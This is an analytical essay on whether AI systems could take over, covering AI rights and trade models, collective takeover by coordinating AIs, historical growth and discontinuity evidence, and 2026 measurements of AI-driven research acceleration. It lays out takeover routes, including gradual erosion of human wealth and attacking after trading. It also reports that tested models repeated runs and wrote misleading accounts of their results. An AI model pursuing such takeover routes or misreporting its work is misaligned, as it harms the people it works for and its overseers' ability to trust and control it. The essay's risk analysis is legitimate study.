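| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects the assumptions that war destroys resources, that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most, and that attacking is better than having to defend.

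A legal right not to be deleted might help restrain the AI, but threatening to punish it would not, because it already expects deletion. In one version of the game, this right leaves the AI with 1,500 if it obeys while people exploit it, and leaves people with 3,500. Neither side would then gain by changing its behaviour. This fails if attacking a side that holds back yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division of 3,999 satisfies both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right whenever it became a burden, and the AI would know this.

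Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner could ignore the courts. But courts could enforce small contracts. If a company agreed to give an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine, and either side cheated, a court could make it pay. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can then make another. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

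In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether a good reputation could take the place of contracts. Salib thought reputation worked best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He also noted that an AI's owner can now take anything the AI earns, so a trading partner's honesty would not be enough to protect the AI.

The step from 1,667 deals to peace is weaker than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If each deal counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only

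3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. One reason to discount future deals is that trade might end, for instance because people switch the AI off. If the AI thought there was more than a 0.06% chance of this between one deal and the next, attacking would be worth more to it than trading, however many deals might lie ahead. With one deal a day, that comes to about a 20% chance each year. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but for any payoffs of this kind, trade restrains the AI only if it thinks trade is likely enough to continue.

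Mistrust causes a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with contracts, a side that expects an attack should still attack, so the bad outcome remains possible. The more long-run trade is worth, the more mistrust the two sides can tolerate. If it is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should keep trading unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 83%. The limit falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to only 0.1% if it is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while people could still exploit AIs without danger, because people would then be giving something up, which would make their good intentions believable.

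They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the model for groups that can't easily destroy or replace each other, which is roughly what moderate power means.

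The argument fails outside that range, as Salib agreed when he spoke to Filan. People can switch off an AI that is too weak, and an AI that is too strong has little to fear from war. Salib and Goldstein also admit that rights could make things worse, because a moderately strong AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong, and then attack. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest that people keep some way to destroy things AIs value, such as the supply of advanced chips. These safeguards work only while people can detect violations and punish them.

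Even a lasting peace could leave people with very little. In another of the article's examples, a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from war, so each would accept any peaceful division that gave it more than that. But if the AIs had a 99% chance of winning, they could expect about 79% from war and people less than 1%. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful division to fighting, but it might leave people with only 1% of all resources.

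### If people have nothing left to trade

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein reply that people might have work to sell even when AIs are better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. For example, an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible might be short of chips. Steering repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. The AI might therefore hire people to look after its servers, even though its robots would do the job better, and give them in return something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

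The argument works only if the AI is short of something people can live without, such as AI chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy, which people need to survive, would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Hanson's example is horses, which could still do some work after cars arrived, but for most of them it wasn't worth the cost of their feed.

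In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs would leave people's property alone even if people produced nothing and lived entirely on their investments. His example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they don't rob Alaskans mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing.

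His evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. In an interview he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war must have caused part of the fall. The larger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who were producing things. AIs that robbed only people who produced nothing would threaten far fewer of the economy's workers.

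In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objected that AIs could agree to rob only those who no longer do useful work. Assadi answered that most AIs will also become obsolete when better ones arrive. An AI with savings could then be robbed just as people could, so it has a reason not to help establish such an agreement. Filan replied that AIs might be much easier to upgrade than people, since engineers can inspect their workings and record exactly what they learned from. An AI that expected upgrades would have less reason to fear being robbed. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too.

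The reply also assumes that AIs will want to own things after they become obsolete. Some might, but one that wanted paperclips could spend everything it had on them while it was still useful. It would then have no savings to steal, so it would lose little if later AIs robbed obsolete ones. How far the precedent protects people therefore depends on what AIs want, and Hanson hoped people would not have to worry about that.

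Assadi, chief of staff at Erdil and Besiroglu's company Mechanize, adds that property rights for AIs would give companies a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to repay them. But wanting loyal AIs wouldn't enable companies to recognise them. An AI with other goals might repay its training costs for years because it needed the company's goodwill.

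### Whether AIs could rewrite the law without people

AIs might respect one another's property but exclude people from the system, and still keep nearly all the benefits of law. Assadi considers several ways this could happen. A single superintelligence could ignore everyone else's rights, but he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5–10%. AIs that were much better than people at making agreements could limit property rights to those with the same skill. Or AIs could limit property rights to other AIs simply because they are AIs.

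He doubts that a gap in skill would be enough. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and uses more sophisticated contracts, but it doesn't take his stall. This comparison has the same weakness as Hanson's. Amazon operates under a government that is stronger than it is and is elected by people like the ice cream seller. If AIs controlled the government too, the seller would need some other protection.

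Assadi also doubts that AIs would unite against people just because they are different. Societies have many natural divisions, most of which don't lead to war. He expects mixed alliances of people and AIs, at least while they work in the same organisations. This seems reasonable for a gradual transition, but it is less convincing once people no longer contribute anything to an alliance.

The history of slavery suggests that a change in the law could be narrower than Assadi expects. He told Filan that people would own companies and land but not AIs, and compared this with the end of slavery, after which people kept other kinds of property. Abolition removed an entire class of property from the law, but owners could see a clear line between slaves and other property, and did not conclude that they would soon lose everything. If AIs ended only humans' property rights, the line might be just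 as clear, and other AIs might feel that their own property was safe.

Salib and Goldstein find some reassurance in how governments treat foreigners. Immigrants and foreign companies usually can't vote, but few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of trading with them, but this would not protect people who had nothing to trade.

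Hanson and Grace both saw danger in a clear line between people and AIs. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advised people to live intermingled with AIs and to minimise formal differences in how institutions treat the two. Grace hoped for so many kinds of AIs, and of mixtures of AI and human, that nobody could say exactly where the law should stop applying. Present law draws a clear line, since it treats all AIs as property and doesn't allow them to own anything.

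Assadi would erase much of this line, but Salib and Goldstein would keep much of it. They would deny AIs the rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, because an AI could use any of them to become dangerously strong, and they would also impose special duties on AIs. Such rules would help keep AIs weak enough for trade to restrain them, but would also give AIs a shared grievance and make clear who belongs on which side. Nobody has shown how to get the benefits of both Hanson's single law and these safeguards.

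Assadi concedes that the stronger side can sometimes benefit from taking everything. The clearest example he knows of is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers met people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities who could negotiate. He thinks AIs are most likely to rob people if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts human society. He thinks they are least likely to do so if they join the economy gradually, so his argument depends on a slow takeoff.

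### Takeover by many AIs together

Even if takeoff is slow, several AIs could take over together. Suppose that ten AIs each hold 9% of the world's wealth and military power, and people hold the other 10%. Hanson would be right that no AI has a decisive strategic advantage, because one that attacked alone would face opponents with ten times its strength. But any six of the AIs would hold 54%, more than the other four and people combined, so people are safe only if enough of the AIs would side with them.

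Grace answers that conspirators would have trouble recruiting without someone reporting them. The risk of being reported depends on how independently the AIs decide. If a plot needs 50 AIs and each has a separate 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only about 8%. If the 50 are copies of one model with the same goals, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance that none reports the plot could be close to 95%. If most AIs are copies of a few models, a world with millions of AIs might contain only a few independent decision-makers, even if the companies that use them compete with each other.

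Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, arguing that copies with identical goals are best described as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. Their model therefore contains no rivalry between AIs, which makes it a poor guide to how such rivalry might protect people. They also warn that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, contract and property rights might no longer give AIs a reason to stay peaceful.

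Assadi replies that coordination is difficult even for perfectly rational agents. An AI can't always prove its abilities without giving away an advantage, and it can't easily bind its future self to a promise. Showing others its code would not solve these problems, because a neural network is opaque even to itself. Several AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a flaw in it. These are good reasons to expect AIs with different goals to mistrust one another, but they apply much less to copies with the same goals, which have little to bargain over. The opacity of neural networks would also make it hard for people to find out which AIs would defend them.

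AIs might be able to take over collectively without a secret plot. If they ran most of the economy, they could vote, lobby or advise their owners in favour of many small changes that each moved some wealth or authority away from people. No single step would look like an attack, so the commitment to defend anyone under attack might never apply. Grace's argument is strongest against sudden robbery and weaker against slow changes that most of the powerful parties find convenient.

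As Hanson points out, a coalition could seize property even without AI. For example, the young could already band together to rob the old. But the young usually love some old people and expect to become old themselves, and AIs may have neither reason for restraint. AI could therefore make such a seizure much more likely.

The total risk of takeover is the chance that one AI takes over alone plus the chance that none does so alone but several do together. If, for illustration, the first were 0.5% and the second 5%, the total would be 5.5%. Someone could then accept everything Hanson says about foom and still put the total risk at eleven times the risk from a single AI. Showing that no AI will have a decisive advantage lowers only the first number. Lowering the second would take evidence that the most powerful AIs will have different enough goals to expose one another's plots, and that some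 of them will want to protect people.

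## What history shows about sudden gains in power

Hanson is confident that no single AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, largely because of history. He relies on evidence about how the human economy has grown over two million years and how large individual innovations tend to be.

### Three eras of growth

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes history as a few long eras, with output doubling at regular intervals within each. Hanson started from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long could estimate early output from population because most people lived close to subsistence until the last few centuries. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates based partly on genetics, which gave him 54 data points from 2 million BC to the present.

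He then looked for the exponential curves that, when combined, came closest to the data. He measured errors in logarithms, so that being 10% out counted equally in 5000 BC and in 1990. In the version he preferred, an older way of life x and a newer one y combine like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power *a* sets how abruptly the new way of life takes over. Hanson estimated it at 2.4 for the change to farming, which was fairly abrupt, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change to industry, which was very gradual, he estimated it at 0.094.

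| Era | Output doubles every | Becomes the larger part in | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In this model, the world was only halfway into the industrial era around 2000, so output was doubling about every 15 years instead of every six.

Hanson forecast the next era by assuming it would speed up growth about as much as earlier eras had. Farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. He also treated the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the era before hunting, which gave a third speed-up. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

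His later forecasts are a little slower. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he estimated that past changes of era made growth 60 to 250 times faster. If output now doubles every 15 years, a similar speed-up would make it double every three weeks to three months, which is close to the "every few months" in his 2023 post. He also observed that each change of era took much less time than output had previously needed to double. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. The next one should therefore take less than 15 years, and in 2023 he put it at roughly a decade.

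Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he thinks the decade would give people plenty of time to notice misbehaving AIs through ordinary testing. But the pace of change would be uneven. In 2008 he wrote that if the next transition is as gradual as the last, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. People who waited for unusual growth figures would have about three years to act.

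### How firm the forecast is

Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together. This version has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the preferred version. It splits the industrial era in two, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 2.6 weeks to four years. The preferred version's narrow range therefore comes from a choice that the data hardly support.

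When Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900, the four-curve version estimated twentieth-century growth more accurately. It implied that output would grow 35-fold, while the preferred version implied 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version has since overestimated growth. Its equation implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years at the start of this century, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

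The early data are also very thin. The doubling time for hunting comes from about three population estimates: 10,000 two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and roughly four million when farming began. These fit steady growth, but they would also fit long stagnation with a few bursts. Hanson acknowledged in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on this era and on early farming are pretty poor.

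There may not have been separate eras at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, with random shocks along the way:

growth rate ≈ s × (output)^B + shocks

Using data from 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. On a suitable graph, the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. If that description is right, there are no past transitions from which to calculate the length of the next one.

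An obvious problem with Roodman's model is that output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047. In 1960, three researchers fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Roodman's model also fits the United States badly, because income per person there has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

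Both models describe total world output and give some reason to expect explosive growth. But they contain no separate countries or companies, so they can't show whether one project would get most of that growth. To answer that question, Hanson needs evidence about how much a single innovation can achieve.

### How often progress jumps

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson wrote that he thought foom, a local explosion in AI capability, was unlikely because it would need an extraordinarily large jump, and innovation is rarely that lumpy. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that even a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths out progress overall.

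Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Suppose AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one big advance, it has a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, including the next one. If it depends on thousands of small steps, people can see roughly how far they have come.

Hanson's favourite measure is citations. But citations follow much the same pattern in every academic field, so they may reflect how academics cite one another more than how discoveries happen. A method that doubles the ability of every AI system could easily collect the same number of citations as a useful survey article. Yudkowsky had asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, and Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that unusually lumpy citations in AI research could.

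AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured technology more directly. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, then looked for historical data on something each invention should have improved. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a machine's output had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new figure broke with it.

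They examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them. Ten events were responsible.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
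| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which it works | 140 |

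A jump measured in years of earlier progress looks enormous if that progress was slow. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. Nuclear weapons were a far larger jump, with roughly 2,000 times the energy of the best earlier explosives. A project with a ten-thousandth of the rest of the world's capability would need a jump five times larger than that to draw level, and it would have to be in overall capability rather than on a single measure.

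Many of these jumps were in things that matter little on their own. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) found that trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. This supports Hanson, since an AI would need to improve at a great many things to overpower everyone.

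*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, argues that big jumps are rare because solving one part of a problem leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. It adds, however, that a large enough paradigm change could replace the whole set of parts with a new one, and past rates would then be a poor guide.

Some of the jumps happened when gradual improvement passed a threshold, which could easily happen with AI. Planes got steadily faster from 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were much faster than ships, so the speed of Atlantic crossings jumped. An AI could likewise improve steadily at research, hacking and planning for years while still needing people to correct its mistakes. If it then became reliable enough to work alone, its power might jump even though its skills had improved gradually.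 Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump in 1957, so such a jump need not be a surprise.

Grace also found that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A project that made the first jump might therefore be entering a period of fast progress, which could help it stay ahead or help its rivals catch up, depending on who learns the new method.

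Both AI trends were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead in recognising images. But progress in two narrow skills is weak evidence about general systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that sudden, broad improvements in AI algorithms are rare but nobody can rule them out, because there is little data.

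AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower than 12 in 38. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, separately counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The post's rough guess is that a third of these, or 8% of all the technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and it says even this may be too high. Grace still found large jumps more common than she had expected. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate extremely low and finds no convincing reason to think a jump is more likely for AI, but treats the question as open.

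### Who gained from earlier transitions

Hanson's critics can cite his own three eras as evidence against his view. In each, a small group found a faster way to grow, and its descendants or methods displaced almost everything else. About 10,000 early humans lived two million years ago, and their descendants now dominate the planet. Farming began among small populations, and few people still live by hunting and gathering. Industry began in Britain, which then had around one percent of the world's people.

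Hanson replied in 2023 that large parts of the world "exploded together" in these transitions, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. He had given a fuller argument in 2008, in *Outside View of Singularity*, where he accepted that the first to adopt a new way of growing do gain an advantage, but argued that the advantage has shrunk each time. He suggested three causes:

- Fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles, so a group that is briefly ahead has less time to multiply.
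- People have become better at sharing information, so a discovery can spread without its discoverers replacing everyone else.
- Economies depend on one another over larger areas, so it is harder for a small group to displace its neighbours.

His reply fails for the first humans. Other human species could not learn to have brains like ours, and they died out, leaving only some genes from interbreeding. Even if this transition was slow, it is a poor example of the whole world gaining power together, because only one of several species survived.

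The reply is about half right for farming. People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, and hunters could learn it from their neighbours. But farmers also multiplied and took over the land. Suppose 100,000 of the world's four million people were farmers. If their numbers doubled every 900 years and the number of hunters stayed the same, farmers would become the majority after a little over five doublings, or nearly 5,000 years. If an AI economy doubled every month, five doublings would take five months.

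The industrial transition fits Hanson's account best. Britain did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours soon copied its methods. But Hanson adds that Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders, and European states went on to rule much of the world. The gains were therefore fairly even only among societies that could quickly adopt the new methods. Rival AI companies may be able to keep up with a leader as France and Belgium kept up with Britain, while people who can't think or copy themselves as fast as AIs may fall behind as the outsiders did.

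Hanson thought the number of generations was the least dependable of the three causes, because the length of a generation can change. Output once doubled about every 9,000 human generations, then about every 36, and now doubles within one. Software could reverse this trend, since hundreds of generations would fit into one doubling if the economy doubled every month and an AI could copy itself in an hour.

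Sharing could also become harder. One reader of the 2008 post pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, since others can see them and work out how they are done, but a company can keep its code on its own servers. AI methods have spread widely so far, as Hanson expected, but this would matter less if the leading companies published nothing.

None of the three transitions ended with one organisation in control. The first humans lived in many bands, farmers in many villages, and even Britain at its height had rivals of similar strength. This is good evidence against a takeover by a single AI. It is much weaker evidence against a collective takeover, because in every case a new kind of population or economy pushed aside an older one without anybody planning it. (Technological leads have sometimes decided wars between particular nations, but that is a smaller prize than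 the world.)

### Which cases to count

How reassuring history looks depends on which past events one compares with AI. If AI is an ordinary technology, the relevant precedents are thousands of small innovations, and a sudden takeover looks extremely unlikely. If it begins a new era of growth, there are three precedents. If it is more like a new intelligent species, the only precedent is the rise of humans, which went badly for other species.

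Hanson's comparisons don't fit together easily. He expects AI to start the next era, which would make it one of the four most important innovations in human history. Citation counts and locomotives are weak evidence about innovations that exceptional. He could answer that even these innovations changed the rate of growth without producing a sudden leap in ability, so the progress that followed still came in small steps. That is reasonable for farming and industry, but it again assumes that AI will resemble them.

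*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that nobody has given a rule for when to extrapolate a trend. Past experience is a good guide to how long a project will take, because people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. That doesn't mean past experience limits what a new kind of machine can do. However, a detailed story about how an AI would take over can also be wrong at any step, and people tend to overlook this when the story is vivid.

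Even if the three transitions are the right comparison, they can't support a figure below one percent by themselves. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases when one knows nothing else. If something has happened k times in n cases, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Given no takeovers by a single group in three transitions, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next transition at one in five. It would take 98 transitions without a takeover to bring that figure down to one percent. One in five is not a good estimate of the actual risk, because we know much more about AI than this count includes. But any case for a lower estimate has to rest on that other knowledge.

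The study of jumps gives a lower figure, but how low depends on whether we count by years or by amount of progress. Large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, so a given trend has about a 1% chance of one in a decade. A takeover would also require the jump to be huge and rivals to be unable to respond, which would bring the risk far below 1%. But Grace also found that these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the trends. If AI makes centuries' worth of progress in a decade, counting by progress seems more natural than counting by years. The chance that AI reaches a dangerous level of ability through a large jump would then be nearer 14%, or somewhat less after allowing for how AI Impacts chose its trends.

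History therefore supports a low starting estimate for a sudden takeover by one project, perhaps a few percent. Hanson's lower estimate of "much less than one percent" also depends on assumptions he listed in 2023, for example that the project could not keep its method secret and that its owners would notice what was happening. People can now check some of these assumptions directly by looking at AI companies and their systems.

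## What tests of current AI systems show

Tests bear most directly on two of Hanson's assumptions: that AI will not find a much faster way to improve itself, and that owners would notice if a system became dangerous. When he first argued this, AI did almost none of the work of AI research, so there was little to measure. By late 2026, AI did a large share of that work, and both AI companies and outside evaluators had published results.

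### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a clear way to check the result. METR was unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised if the improvement was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

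*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny, gives the numbers behind the estimate. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many test scores into one. METR estimated that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the tests.

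METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which expects an intelligence explosion soon. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

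If AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, its contribution is not modest. But at the bottom of METR's range, progress is only 10% faster, and AI's share of that would be about 8%. The tests are also becoming less informative, because Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

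People outside Anthropic would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when one includes the models Anthropic was using internally.

### What agents do at OpenAI

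OpenAI has measured how its own researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports daily use of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

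Spending measures effort rather than results, but the November report also estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

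Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so these percentages don't come from a fixed test. They overstate what agents can do if researchers mostly delegate work they expect an agent to manage, and understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve. In the September report, OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the cases where that system couldn't tell.

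The same report shows how much people still contributed. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI also warned that counts of code and experiments are easier to collect than to interpret, partly because its supply of computing power had also grown.

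### AI working without people

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a new method by itself. They used SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the tested models to have seen it. Without internet access, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time to develop a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

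Neither Sol's technique nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have copied methods that Sol could already see. After Owen and Bye corrected for the slower training and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, 15% remained. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and both wrote misleading accounts of what they had achieved.

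Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still struggled to make its technique work. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the technique from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and further credits for experiments to write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

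The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unused. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

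Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the grades were very low, and a second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without human research input. AI reviewers thought the papers were good enough, or nearly good enough, for a conference workshop but not for the main programme, and they rated the novelty low.

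Agents do better at a research organisation's more routine work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning projects. The best models scored 65% on average. In a colleague's earlier, smaller test of a similar kind, AI failed every task.

### How both sets of results can be true

METR studied a company in which people work with AI, but Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues tested AI working on its own. A tool that can't run a research project can still make the people who run one much faster. Weak links limit the gain, as they do in the growth models. If researchers spend 30% of their time on things AI can't help with, such as choosing what to study, and AI makes everything else 20 times as fast, they work about three times as fast, even if the AI contributes no good ideas. In a discussion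 of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's figures for code, a reader made the similar point that if everything other than coding takes up half of working time and nothing can replace it, even instant coding will only double output.

The speed-up of Anthropic's researchers may be much larger than the speed-up of its models' progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. If a share s of earlier progress came from software, doubling total progress requires software to improve faster by a factor of

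1 + 1/s

The required speedup in software progress is 3 times if software accounted for half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times if it accounted for two thirds. If experiments matter as much as thinking and σ is 1, making software progress three times as fast requires nine times as much thinking. Cotra uses a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found.

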